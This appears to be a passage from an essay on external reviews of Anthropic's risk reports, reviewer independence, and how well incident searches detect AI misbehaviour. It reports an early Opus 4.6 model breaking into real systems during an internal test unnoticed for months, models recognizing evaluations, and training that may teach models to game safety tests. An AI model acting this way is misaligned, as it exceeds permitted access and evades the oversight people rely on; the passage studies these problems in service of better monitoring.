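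In METR's outside review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, so Anthropic had selected the evidence. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to censor the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers would normally never see a review that a developer had blocked.

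A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review of the same topic in the February edition, METR had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

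Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts against the idea that those ties decide its conclusions. The objection about access is stronger, because a reviewer whose access depends on the developer cannot insist on seeing records the developer would rather not show.

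More authority would not solve every problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on the tests that companies report.

### Records of what somebody noticed

In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that the alignment assessment was weaker because the model recognized tests, and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems during an internal test in January, but nobody discovered this until August. METR's statement about public use was still true, but the absence of known incidents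 was weaker evidence of low risk than it appeared.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a longer, previously unnoticed gap of eleven months in one of its safety classifiers.

A wider search reduces this problem but does not remove it. Anthropic's search of 481 million records found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Even if those four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all of them would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a search that detects only 47 percent of such incidents. The sample was not random, because it consisted of incidents that earlier searches had been able to find. The first scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it could not detect other kinds of harm.

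Published incident counts are a poor way to compare developers, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does not search. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other companies. A developer's silence about such incidents is therefore weak evidence that its models are safer.
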